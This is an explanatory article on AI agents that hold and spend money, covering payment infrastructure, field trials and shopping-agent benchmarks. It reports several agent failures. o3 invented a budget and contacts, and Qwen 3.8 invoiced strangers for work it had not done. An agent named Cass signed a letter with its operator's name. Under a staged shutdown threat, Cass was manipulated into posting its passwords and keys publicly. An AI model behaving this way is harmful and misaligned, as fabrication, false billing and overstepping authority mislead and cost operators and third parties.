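# AI agents with money to spend: what they can accomplish, and where they hire people

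## How an AI agent with a budget pursues a goal

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions and react to their results. Some agents can also spend money. An agent's operator, the person or company that deploys it, sets its goal and gives it a funded card or bank account. The agent can then order goods, rent services and hire people to carry out steps toward the goal.

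Money matters to an AI agent's work because software has no hands and no legal identity. An agent cannot carry a box of books up a flight of stairs, own the books, or owe rent on the room. But it can pay a courier to carry the box, and a company can sign the lease and leave the rest to the agent. Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, signed the lease for a café in Stockholm and then gave an agent named Mona a budget and full authority over operations, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

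If the arrangement works well, one person with a modest budget and no staff could run projects that used to need an organisation. This appeals to businesses but worries writers on AI risk, some of whom argue that a system trying to seize power could pay people to do its physical work.

### What an agent does

For years, people used the word "agent" to mean different things. *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Willison settled on this definition after collecting 211 definitions on Twitter.

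A language model on its own only produces text. A tool is an action that the model may request, such as searching the web, sending an email or charging a card. To use one, the model writes a short structured request, called a tool call, that names the tool and gives the details (for an email, the address, subject and message). Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the result and chooses its next step. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal or meets a stopping condition, such as a limit on the number of rounds.

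Many tools work through a programmatic interface, a fixed set of commands that lets one program use another's service without opening a web page. An agent can order directly from a printing firm that has such an interface. Some marketplaces for human work have one too, so software can post a listing, which is a paid task advertised to workers. If a supplier has no interface, the agent can still write an email or use a web browser much as a person would.

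Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer sets the steps in advance. A workflow can pay the same invoice every month, but it could not organise an event, because what to do next depends on how venues reply. Anthropic recommends agents for this kind of open-ended problem, but warns that they cost more and that their errors can compound, as later steps build on earlier mistakes. To counter this, it says agents should get "ground truth" from their environment at each step and pause for human judgement at checkpoints or when they are stuck.

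Memory makes this harder over long jobs. As Willison points out, the record of earlier tool calls serves as short-term memory, and longer-term memory needs more tools, such as a file where the agent keeps notes. A false note will mislead the agent for as long as it stays in the file.

### A book sale on $2,000

Suppose a residents' association (the operator) gives an agent $2,000 and asks it to hold a one-day sale of second-hand books. The agent works in a cycle of planning, paying, delegating, checking and revising.

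The agent starts with a plan: a Saturday six weeks away, a hall near a bus route, about a thousand books, and a budget of $1,670 that leaves $330 in reserve. It then makes purchases with the association's money and under the association's authority, which is called delegated purchasing. It hires people for the steps that require physical work. In one marketplace listing, it asks for somebody with a van to collect the books from a house-clearance firm and stack them in the hall. The marketplace keeps the fee in escrow, meaning a third party holds it until the agent accepts the work. The listing requires a photograph of the open boxes inside the hall as proof of completion.

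| Step | Who or what does it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the date, draft the budget, compare halls | Agent | – |
| Use of the hall for a day | Bought as a service | $350 |
| Signature on the hire agreement | Legal person (the association) | – |
| One-day liability insurance | Legal person, as policyholder | $90 |
| About 1,000 used books | Bought as goods | $400 |
| Hire and delivery of tables | Bought as a service | $120 |
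| Poster design, web page, answers to emails | Agent | – |
| Printing | Bought as a service | $50 |
| Online advertising | Bought as a service | $120 |
| Collecting the books by van | Worker | $160 |
| Putting up posters in shop windows | Worker | $60 |
| Setting up, selling and packing away: two people, eight hours | Workers | $320 |
| Account that receives the card payments | Legal person, as account holder | – |
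| Comparing photographs and receipts with the plan | Agent | – |

The driver's photograph shows mould on a quarter of the books, so the agent spends $150 of the reserve on a second lot and $80 on another van trip, which brings the total to $1,900. On the day, the two sellers sell 800 books at $2.50 each, for $2,000.

Checking is the weak point of this cycle. An agent writing software can run the program and read the error message itself, but in the hall it could see only what the driver chose to photograph. If he had sent a picture of closed boxes, the agent would not have known about the mould until the customers found it.

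Unlike the steps that need hands, those marked "legal person" require a human being or an organisation that the law treats as able to hold rights and owe duties. The agent can find the hall, negotiate the price and fill in the form, but a legal person has to be responsible if a table collapses on a visitor. Willison makes the general point with a 1979 training slide in which IBM argued that computers should make no management decisions because nobody can hold a computer accountable.

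Something close to the book sale has happened. In May 2025 the agents in AI Village, a project in which several AI agents pursue a shared goal in public view, chose their own goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* records that 23 people gathered in San Francisco on 18 June. The agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the story, made the slides, website and sign-up form, recruited a master of ceremonies and sent out a feedback survey afterwards.

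The search for a venue went badly. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how OpenAI's o3, which was responsible for finding one, invented a budget, a phone and a list of contacts. The other agents tended to believe such claims and write them into their memories, which is the compounding of errors that Anthropic warned about. On day 20, the human organisers told the agents to give up on venues and pick a park. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* reports that the agents also worked for a time with a 93-person mailing list that had never existed, and counts 33 days of work in all.

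These were models from early 2025, and the organisers stepped in at the decisive moment. In 2026 the project itself set a similar goal for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6. AI Digest recounts that the project gave these models an experienced San Francisco event organiser from the start, and that she offered them two venues when she arrived. The later event is therefore little evidence of whether newer models could have found a venue alone.

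### Where the question comes from

The idea of software that hires people is older than the language models that could do it. Vitalik Buterin's *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (2014) set out to classify the autonomous organisations that cryptocurrency developers were then proposing. Buterin is a founder of Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as recording payments. One kind was the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. Early Days of Ethereum summarises a DAO as an entity that exists on the internet, makes its own decisions, and relies on hiring people for the tasks it cannot do. The plan provided no way for the software to make judgements, since fixed code cannot compare two halls or assess a driver's excuse.

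Language models began to fill that gap in 2023. In March, the "HustleGPT" experiment gave GPT-4 a budget of $100, and a person carried out the steps it proposed. Information Age treats the experiment as a forerunner of later tests. In another test that year, GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA.

The best-known formulation came from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division. In 1950, Alan Turing had proposed judging a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a human's. *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023) argued that language models had nearly passed that test and that the result revealed little about what they could do in the world. Suleyman's "Modern Turing Test" gives an AI $100,000 and instructs it to turn that into $1 million "on a retail web platform in a few months".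 Fortune (2023) had reported the proposal a month earlier from his forthcoming book, adding that the product idea should be original.

To pass, the AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. Suleyman left it to a human to approve various points, open the bank account and sign, which are much the same steps that fall to the residents' association in the book sale. He thought such a system might be as little as two years away, and that there should be a discussion, and probably a pause, before anybody released one.

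*Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that in January 2026, two and a half years later, he was still watching for the test as the next big milestone, and had by then added the word "legally" to it.

Very few competent shopkeepers multiply their capital by ten within months, so an agent could fail the test and still be worth employing. A single success might also owe much to luck with one product. And the test uses one sum of money to measure several abilities, when an agent may have some and lack others.

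### Three meanings of "accomplish"

Finishing one errand, running an enterprise for months, and earning more than the work costs are different kinds of success. The book sale succeeded as an errand, since the hall opened and people bought books. It tested very little of the agent's ability to run an enterprise for months, because the job had an end date. The sale brought in $100 more than the agent had paid out, but that doesn't count the cost of the model's computation. If that came to $150, the association lost $50.

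There is fairly good evidence that AI agents can carry out errands. Even early-2025 models got 23 people to come to a park, with some help when they got stuck, and later models have filled orders from strangers.

Much of the evidence on long-running businesses comes from simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model manage a simulated vending-machine business for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. On the September 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra came first with an average of about $15,500 over five runs, and Claude Opus 5 followed with about $11,200. These models can evidently run a business coherently over a very long series of decisions. But the simulation involved no real suppliers or customers, and a vending-machine business does not have to seek out buyers.

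Agents have done worse on the third meaning in field trials, which use real money and real people. In July 2026, Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* described a 24-hour run in which the model had $350, a computer and a working iPhone app to promote. The app went from 61 to 66 users and earned no new revenue, and the agent's balance fell to $250.50. The agent made some sound changes to the app's code, then spent most of the day searching for a way to reach customers.

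The firm repeated the exercise with seven models for 72 hours, giving each $300 and the instruction to make as much money as possible. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports no revenue. One model, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had not done, and the firm voided them at once. The agents spent about $360 on purchases, while running the models cost around $2,800, or about $400 per agent, which was more than each agent's budget.

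Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which appeared in December 2026, is the trial closest in spirit to Suleyman's. In it, AI agents think up their own businesses and compete for real profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000, a bank account and a debit card for each business. The rules forbade unsolicited messages and required delivery within 24 hours.

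| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All fifteen businesses lost money, for a total of $2,742 before computing costs. The ranking is by profit, so the model that sold nothing came first. Fable did by far the most business. Its same-day funeral programme business took in $338 from two sales but lost $503, the largest loss of the fifteen, while an Astra business with no customers lost only $18.

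Three days is a harsh test, and many human founders would also have been losing money by then, since advertising costs money at once and a reputation takes longer to build. The advertising results are more telling than the losses. All 12 sales came through Google Ads, and Fable turned 1.7 per cent of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. The agents could build a shop, take payment and deliver, but were weakest at persuading strangers to buy. GPT-6.2 Astra had the further difficulty that it would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it filed 21 requests for human help. It had a debit card from the first hour, but a card only lets an agent pay, while agreeing to terms commits the business to a contract.

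## The permissions an agent needs to hold and spend money

To trade, an agent needs an account with money in it, a debit card, an identity that banks and merchants accept, and authority to make agreements for its operator. Some agents also get credit, which changes how much the operator can lose. Several parties grant these permissions, so an agent with money and a valid card may still be unable to buy a plane ticket because the airline doesn't sell to agents.

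| Permission | Who grants it | What it makes possible | Cap | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded account | A bank or wallet provider accepts the operator, who gives the agent access | Holding money and receiving income | The balance, if there is no overdraft | Move the money out or cancel the agent's login |
| Way to pay | A card issuer, payment network or wallet provider | Buying wherever merchants take that method | A limit per purchase, merchant or month, and an expiry date | Freeze the card or cancel its substitute number |
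| Accepted identity | Banks check the operator, and each merchant decides whether to admit the agent | Opening accounts and getting through a checkout | Each site's own rules | The bank closes the account, the merchant blocks the agent, or the operator changes the passwords |
| Credit | A card issuer, supplier or pay-later lender, on the strength of the operator's record | Buying before the money has come in | The credit limit | Cut the limit, although existing debts remain |
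| Authority to commit the operator | The operator | Accepting terms, ordering and hiring | Instructions on the kind and size of agreement | Withdraw it and inform suppliers |

### The account and the virtual card

An operator can open a separate bank account for a project, move the budget into it and give the agent access. If the account has no overdraft, the bank refuses any payment larger than the balance. This cap doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, so it holds even if a note in the agent's memory lists twice the real budget.

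A virtual card, which is a card number without the plastic, narrows the permission further. An operator can create one within minutes through a bank or a card-issuing firm. For the book sale, the residents' association could create one that works only at the printer's, has a $50 limit and expires in two weeks. The agent enters the number on the printer's checkout page. The printer's bank then sends a request through the card network to the issuer, whose software checks the amount and merchant against the limits and approves or declines the payment within seconds. The money usually moves a day or two later.

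Virtual cards work at most online shops, because the merchant needs no new software and may never learn that an agent placed the order. But the agent holds the card number, and anyone who gets it from the agent can spend up to the limit wherever the card's rules allow. Freezing the card stops new charges but does not cancel agreements, so if the agent has signed up for a year's subscription, the association may still owe the remaining months.

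### Substitute card numbers

Visa and Mastercard announced schemes for agents in the spring of 2025, called Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. Both rely on tokens, which are numbers that stand in for the customer's real card. The network can tie a token to one agent and cancel it without replacing the card. Mastercard wants agents to use tokens for cards that customers already have, so existing rewards and controls carry over, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026).

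OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched on 13 November 2026, is a consumer product that uses payment tokens. OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and it serves the company's "dots" agents, which browse the web on their own cloud computers. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the user adds a card once, then reviews the items, total and card before each purchase and approves it with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan. The payment network then issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date. The agent pays with the token, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real card details.

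Requiring users to approve every purchase limits spending tightly, but the agent then cannot buy anything while its user is asleep. OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents make purchases without approval, within limits on spending, category or time period. The wallet did not offer this option at launch, when it was available only to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US.

Agents still account for very little card spending. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa had nearly 50 live AI partners in October 2026 and expected to double that number within months. But Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said agents' purchases would remain "very small" compared with the rest of Visa's business through 2027. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but did not disclose how many came from agents. In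 July, Mastercard cited an estimate that agents handle 0.4 per cent of e-commerce transactions worldwide, or 0.2 per cent by value. If that is right, the average purchase through an agent is about half the size of the average online purchase.

### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI and Stripe, a payments company, took a different route in September 2025 with the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which connects an agent directly to a merchant's checkout. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* and OpenAI's *Key concepts* set out how a payment works:

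1. The buyer saves a payment method in ChatGPT and chooses something to buy.
2. OpenAI prepares a one-time payment request, with a maximum amount and an expiry that match the chosen goods.
3. The request goes to the merchant's payment provider, the firm that processes its card payments, which returns a token for that purchase alone.
4. OpenAI passes the token to the merchant, who charges it and handles the order like any other.

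The first such token was Stripe's "shared payment token", which Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* defines as a limited reference to a payment method in the agent's Stripe account. The Agentic Commerce Protocol is also open to other companies' agents. Merchants can accept or decline each agent or transaction, according to the protocol's site.

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, a feature that let people buy inside ChatGPT, with Etsy and Shopify as partners. By 3 March 2026, only around a dozen Shopify merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. After finding that people researched products in ChatGPT without completing the purchase there, OpenAI moved purchases into retailers' own apps within ChatGPT. TechRound reports that OpenAI continued to develop its protocol with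 Stripe.

ChatGPT Wallet avoids part of this problem. An agent enters the token on the merchant's existing payment page, so the merchant has to allow the agent onto its site but does not have to build a special connection.

### Stablecoin wallets and x402

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer aims to keep its value fixed, usually at one US dollar. To spend it, an agent needs a wallet, which is software that signs transfers with a secret number called a private key. In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched x402, a payment protocol for such wallets. It is named after an old and little-used web response code, 402 "Payment Required".

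Suppose an agent needs one page from a paid database. When it requests the page, the database's server replies with the 402 code and a price of two cents. The agent's wallet signs a stablecoin payment, and the agent sends it to the server. According to crypto.news, verification is then automatic, and the server can release the page. The agent doesn't need an account with the database or a checkout form. Card fees would make a two-cent sale pointless, so stablecoins have an advantage for purchases this small.

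They also make the first permission in the table less necessary. Any program can generate a private key, and whoever has the key controls the money, so an agent could in principle hold funds without a bank's consent. But exchanges that turn stablecoins into dollars generally check their customers' identities, and the issuer of USDC, the stablecoin Coinbase favours, can freeze the balance at a particular address. An operator can limit the risk by putting only a few dollars in the wallet or by keeping the key away from the agent. According to the infrastructure vendor BlockEden.xyz, an agent using Coinbase's Agentic Wallet requests transfers through a tool call and never handles the key. These precautions matter more than they would with a card, because there is no card issuer to reverse a mistaken transfer.

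The x402 protocol handles many transactions but little money. It passed 100 million transactions on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, within nine months, according to Chainalysis figures reported by crypto.news. But PaymentsJournal reported in 2026 that it averaged about 131,000 transactions a day over one month, worth roughly $28,000 a day in total, or about 21 cents each. At that rate, it would handle about $10 million a year. The transaction count also overstates how much agents were buying, because developers used x402 to launch joke cryptocurrencies during an early surge. On 23 July 2026, Coinbase let all its business customers accept USDC from agents, which Stablecoin Insider described as early infrastructure for "a market that barely exists yet".

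### One mandate from signature to settlement

Payment systems generally assume that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. When an agent clicks instead, the merchant can't easily tell whether anyone authorised the purchase, or whether the agent misunderstood its instructions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which appeared in September 2025, addresses this with a spending mandate, a signed record of what an agent may buy, from whom, up to what sum and until when. AP2 does not move money itself, as the payments vendor Eco points out, so the payment still has to be made by card, bank transfer or stablecoin.

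AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes one version of the permission for a user who approves each basket and another for a user who is away. For example, the association's treasurer might want the agent to rent tables by Friday while she is at work, from either of two firms and for no more than $120.

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, which state limits and leave the exact basket undecided. One covers what it may buy and the other how it may pay. Each includes an expiry date and the agent's public key, which lets others check the agent's signature.
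2. The treasurer reads the limits on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model involved, and signs.
3. The agent finds twelve tables for $115, and the hire firm sends it a signed checkout listing the tables and the price.
4. The agent draws up "closed" mandates for this basket alone and signs them with its own key. They contain a hash of the checkout, a short code that would no longer match if anybody altered the price or the items.
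5. The agent sends both payment mandates to the credential provider, for example the wallet company that stores the association's card. The provider checks the signatures, confirms that $115 falls within the limit and releases a payment credential.
6. The agent gives this credential to the hire firm together with the checkout mandates. The firm confirms that the basket matches its offer and meets the treasurer's conditions.
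7. The firm's payment processor confirms that the credential is for this checkout, then charges the card. Signed receipts go to the agent and the credential provider.
8. The card network settles the payment as it would any other. The firm has its money a day or two later, and $115 appears on the association's statement.

Ordinary code with fixed rules does all the checking. A persuasive message can mislead a language model, but it can't make this code accept a $150 charge against a $120 limit. If the treasurer later disputes the charge, the mandates and receipts record what she approved and what the firm agreed to supply. They don't show whether the tables were good, or whether the other firm had better ones for $80.

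AP2 offers weaker protection against an agent that tries to use one open mandate for several purchases, each below the limit. It forbids the agent to present the mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and the specification elsewhere classes the agent as a potential attacker. A credential provider that wants a firm cap would have to keep its own record of what each mandate has already paid for. AP2 also recommends setting the earliest expiry date that leaves the agent time to finish, which limits the damage if something goes wrong.

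More than 60 firms backed AP2 at its launch, including American Express, Mastercard, PayPal and Coinbase, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. This backing is weak evidence that AP2 is being used. Mastercard and Coinbase have their own schemes, and AP2 was still changing in April 2026, when version 0.2 replaced the launch version's three kinds of mandate with the two described here.

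### Whose name is on the account

Laws against money laundering require banks in most countries to identify their customers. A person typically has to give a name, date of birth and address and show an official document. A company has to supply its registration papers and identify the people who own or control it. An agent has none of these, and it could not be the account holder even if it did, because it is not a legal person. The operator therefore passes the checks, and the agent works under the operator's name.

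Merchants need to distinguish customers' agents from programs that test stolen card numbers, and defences against those programs often block agents too. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that websites may block agents inadvertently. OpenAI's agents therefore sign their web requests so that a shop's firewall can recognise them. Visa is working on the same problem with Visa CLI, its wallet for agents. The November 2026 version uses payment credentials for verification, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). This makes some sense, because a bank has already checked the person it issued the card to.

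A merchant can refuse to sell to an agent that has proof of identity. United Airlines announced in November 2026 that it would block agents from booking tickets, Constantin reports, and Amazon does not let them buy on its site. Schwab and JPMorgan also block AI agents.

The mathematician Hannah Fry ran into several of these problems in a 2026 experiment. Fry and Brendan Maginnis, who runs the software company Sourcery AI, built an agent on the open-source framework OpenClaw and gave it email, social media accounts, a payment card and about two weeks. The agent named itself Cassandra, or Cass. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes what happened next, based on Fry's video.

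Fry asked the agent Cass to report a pothole in Greenwich, London, and let it use her identity to do so. Cass filed a complaint with the right address, but it also wrote to her member of Parliament and signed the letter with Fry's real name.

Cass next tried to buy 50 paperclips. It found a bargain but could not get past the seller's anti-bot checks, and it ran up more than $100 in AI usage costs while trying. The newsletter writer tapen explains in *A Postscript about Claude Mythos* that the software re-sent the entire chat history to the model for every decision, so each step cost more than the last. A limit on purchases would not have helped, because Cass never bought anything. The operator needs a separate cap on AI usage costs.

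Cass did better at setting up a business, designing a novelty mug and opening an online shop without instructions on how to do it. The team then threatened to switch it off and erase its memory unless it made a sale by 9 a.m. Cass emailed a newspaper's technology editor about the deadline and pitched the mug to London's Science Museum, but made no sales.

The last test was the most serious for anyone who gives an agent a card. The team introduced Cass to an engineer called George, who was really Fry on another phone, and told it to share nothing sensitive with him. When George claimed that Cass was about to lose its memory and could recover only by disclosing everything, Cass gave him its passwords and the keys to its online services, then posted them on a public website.

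Fry's team set out to provoke failures in a single agent, so the experiment does not measure how often agents leak secrets. It does show that the risk depends heavily on which secrets an agent can access. An agent with a setup like ChatGPT Wallet's has no real card number to reveal, and a thief who learned a virtual card's number could spend only up to its limit. A leaked password is worse because it can let a stranger do anything the operator's account permits.

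### Credit

When an agent spends from a cash balance, payments fail once the balance reaches zero. Credit removes this limit, and an agent may come across credit in several forms.

The issuer of a company credit card pays the merchant and bills the company later, usually once a month. An operator can give an agent such a card, as Andon Labs did with Luna, an agent that manages a shop. Supplier credit requires no card. The wholesaler often checks the buyer's payment record, then delivers the goods with an invoice due in, say, 30 days. A pay-later lender pays the shop at once and collects from the buyer in instalments. It can approve a loan at the checkout in seconds, so an agent could easily borrow in its operator's name while making a purchase.

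In each case the lender relies on the operator for repayment. Lenders want a borrower who has income, assets and a repayment history and who can be sued, and an agent meets none of these requirements. The operator could also delete the agent at any time. Lenders to small companies often ask the owner for a personal guarantee as well, which means the owner can lose personal savings if the company cannot pay.

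The book sale shows how credit increases the possible loss. With $2,000 in an account and no credit, the association could lose up to $2,000 on purchases. Suppose it also has a card with a $5,000 limit, and a book dealer allows it $3,000 on 30-day terms. An agent that expects a huge crowd could then spend $10,000. If the sale still brings in only $2,000, the association loses $8,000, four times its deposit. After it puts the $2,000 toward its debts, it still owes $6,000 before interest.

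Credit also delays the warning that an agent has overspent. An agent that pays cash finds out when the bank declines a payment, but one that buys on 30-day terms may see $2,000 in its account and keep ordering, unless its notes record every unpaid invoice. Card sales can create a similar hidden debt, because customers may dispute a charge weeks later, after the agent has spent the money. The debit cards and $1,000 budgets in Andon Labs' fifteen-business trial limited this risk, so the agents' modest losses are a poor guide to what they would lose with a credit line.

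Under UK law, a consumer who pays by bank transfer, or usually by debit card, has spent their own money and must try to recover it, while a credit card purchase can bring the lender into the dispute (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). ChatGPT Wallet accepts only credit cards, not debit or virtual cards, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (2026). Its users keep their card's dispute rights, but they can't cap their losses with a small prepaid balance, so they have to rely on reading each basket before they approve it.

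### Authority to commit the operator

Every purchase is also an agreement, and some agreements cost far more than the first payment. A $50 deposit on a hall may come with a $500 cancellation charge. An agent can also accept a builder's $5,000 quote by email without paying anything that day, so a card limit won't stop it.

Only the operator can grant this authority. GPT-6.2 Astra caused delays by refusing websites' terms. An operator could avoid such delays with a written instruction that, for example, lets the agent accept standard terms for one-off purchases below $200 but requires it to ask before agreeing to a subscription, loan, lease or job offer. Liability law determines how far an operator is bound when its agent ignores such an instruction.

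Payment software can enforce a spending limit, but a limit on promises is harder to enforce because an agent can make a promise in any email it sends. The operator can route outgoing agreements through a person or a filter, though this causes some delay. The association can freeze a card in seconds, but to revoke the agent's authority to make promises, it would have to write to every supplier the agent has dealt with, and it may need the agent's notes to identify them.

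## Buying goods and online services

Suppose the treasurer of the residents' association asks its agent to buy a trolley for moving the books, for under $80 and with delivery by Thursday. The agent has to interpret the request, search for trolleys, compare them, pay for one, and sort out the problem if the order arrives late or wrong. Agents still often fail at such errands. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, reports that shopping agents failed nearly half the time in a test by Visa. Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse scored highest.

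A failure rate doesn't show which stage went wrong. For that, researchers use simulated markets, where they know the right answer and can change one thing at a time. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe one that Microsoft built. Some agents bought for customers and others sold for restaurants or contractors, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want two particular dishes and outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received priced offers and paid for one. The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

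utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any, and value is twice the order's average price. A dinner that costs $20 on average therefore has a value of $40. If the agent orders one that meets every requirement for $18, it scores 40 − 18 = 22. A $15 dinner without the required outdoor seating scores 0 − 15 = −15.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total when the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses. They did worse when they had to find the businesses themselves, but still better than a rule of buying the cheapest matching menu without checking the amenities.

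### Interpreting the request

The treasurer's message doesn't mention that the hall has three steps at the door or that the trolley must fold to fit in her car. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested how well agents discover such unstated needs. The researchers, who work for the shopping platform Shopee, built 662 tasks from real Amazon products and reviews. They put some requirements in the shopper's request, some in a profile the agent had to look up, and some in answers the shopper gave only if the agent asked the right question. The agent had to recommend one product within 100 tool calls.

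Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the seven models, with a correct product in 57.1 per cent of tasks. Requirements that the request only hinted at caused many of the failures. The models averaged 51.8 per cent on tasks with at most one such hint and 27.2 per cent on tasks with three or more. Adding requirements that the shopper stated outright did not lower scores in this way, so the treasurer would probably get better results by writing "it must go up three steps" than by hinting at it.

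GPT-5.4 questioned the shopper in every task and Opus 4.6 seldom asked anything, yet both met about 70 per cent of the requirements outside the original request. Almost every model read the shopper's profile, but the failures came mostly from not using the information in it.

### Searching

*Agentic Commerce World* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. In 60 of the tasks, the agents worked with a catalogue of 785,022 listings, which they could filter, sort and open one at a time. The models averaged 94 per cent on submitting actions that the market's rules allowed, but only 76 per cent on search and 74 per cent on the final decision. The best three models scored about 90 per cent overall.

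Agents can make worse purchases when they see more search results. In Magentic Marketplace, showing agents 100 results instead of three cut customers' total utility by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the longer lists led agents to contact unsuitable businesses and accept their early offers.

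Search can also lead an agent to a fake shop. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* warned before Black Friday 2026 that AI assistants were steering shoppers to sites that scammers had built with AI. An agent that trades well may still be poor at avoiding fraud. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), eighteen models each ran a simulated online shop for a year and bargained with suppliers. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, multiplying its starting money by about 14, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first at avoiding fraud and in the middle for earnings. The association can reduce this risk with a spending mandate that names the permitted shops, but the agent could then miss bargains elsewhere.

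### Comparing offers

An agent that asks three shops for a price may accept the first adequate offer and miss a better one that arrives a minute later. In Magentic Marketplace, every model chose the first offer to arrive 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and the third was almost never chosen. If many buyers use such agents, a shop gains more from replying quickly than from cutting its prices.

Position on a web page has a similar effect. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop with eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products' positions and randomly varied their prices, ratings, review counts and badges, so any consistent change in the agents' choices had to come from these features. A product that Claude Sonnet 4 chose 4.5 per cent of the time in the bottom right corner was chosen about five times as often in the middle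 of the top row. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column instead.

The researchers summarised the results with a standard model of choice. Each product has a score, U, that adds up the effects of its position, badges, price and reviews. The probability that the agent picks product j is

P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k)

where the sum runs over all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop added 1.06 to U. Since exp(1.06) is about 2.9, the badge nearly tripled the product's odds. The table shows what several changes would do to a product that an agent otherwise picks 10 per cent of the time.

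| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

With Claude Sonnet 4, a seller whose product gained the badge could raise its price by 92 per cent and still be chosen as often as before. The price of a $40 trolley could rise to about $77, just within the treasurer's limit.

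These results don't show that agents choose worse than people, because people also favour products at the top of a page, and Allouah and colleagues did not give human shoppers the same test. But agents bring a new kind of instability, because a seller could suddenly lose customers when a model is updated, without having changed anything itself. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top one.

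Telling agents to ignore position did little to reduce the bias. It also persisted when the researchers replaced the page with a plain ranked list of product data, like those that shops supply through APIs. An operator who wants a fairer comparison could use ordinary software to shuffle the list several times and check whether the agent's choice changes.

Newer models still make obvious mistakes when choosing products. In one purchase that Fan and colleagues examined, the shopper asked for the highest-quality product that cost no more than $140 and had at least a one-year warranty. Claude Sonnet 5 found two suitable products and bought the $91 one, which had a quality score of 82, instead of the $108 one, which scored 96. The payment went through because the order broke no rules.

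### How sellers steer agents

A seller can influence a buying agent by rewording a product description, without lying or hacking. Allouah and colleagues told an AI model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent without inventing features. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but some of the others had large effects. One mousepad gained 21.8 percentage points of market share with GPT-4.1.

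Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much extra a buyer's agent will pay for a product because of one persuasive sentence in its description. They showed a model two matching pairs of headphones or two matching coffee machines, added a sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Six of the sentences they tested won at least 95 per cent of choices when prices were equal, but the models would pay only 1.6 per cent extra for the weakest of the six and 21.4 per cent extra for the strongest.

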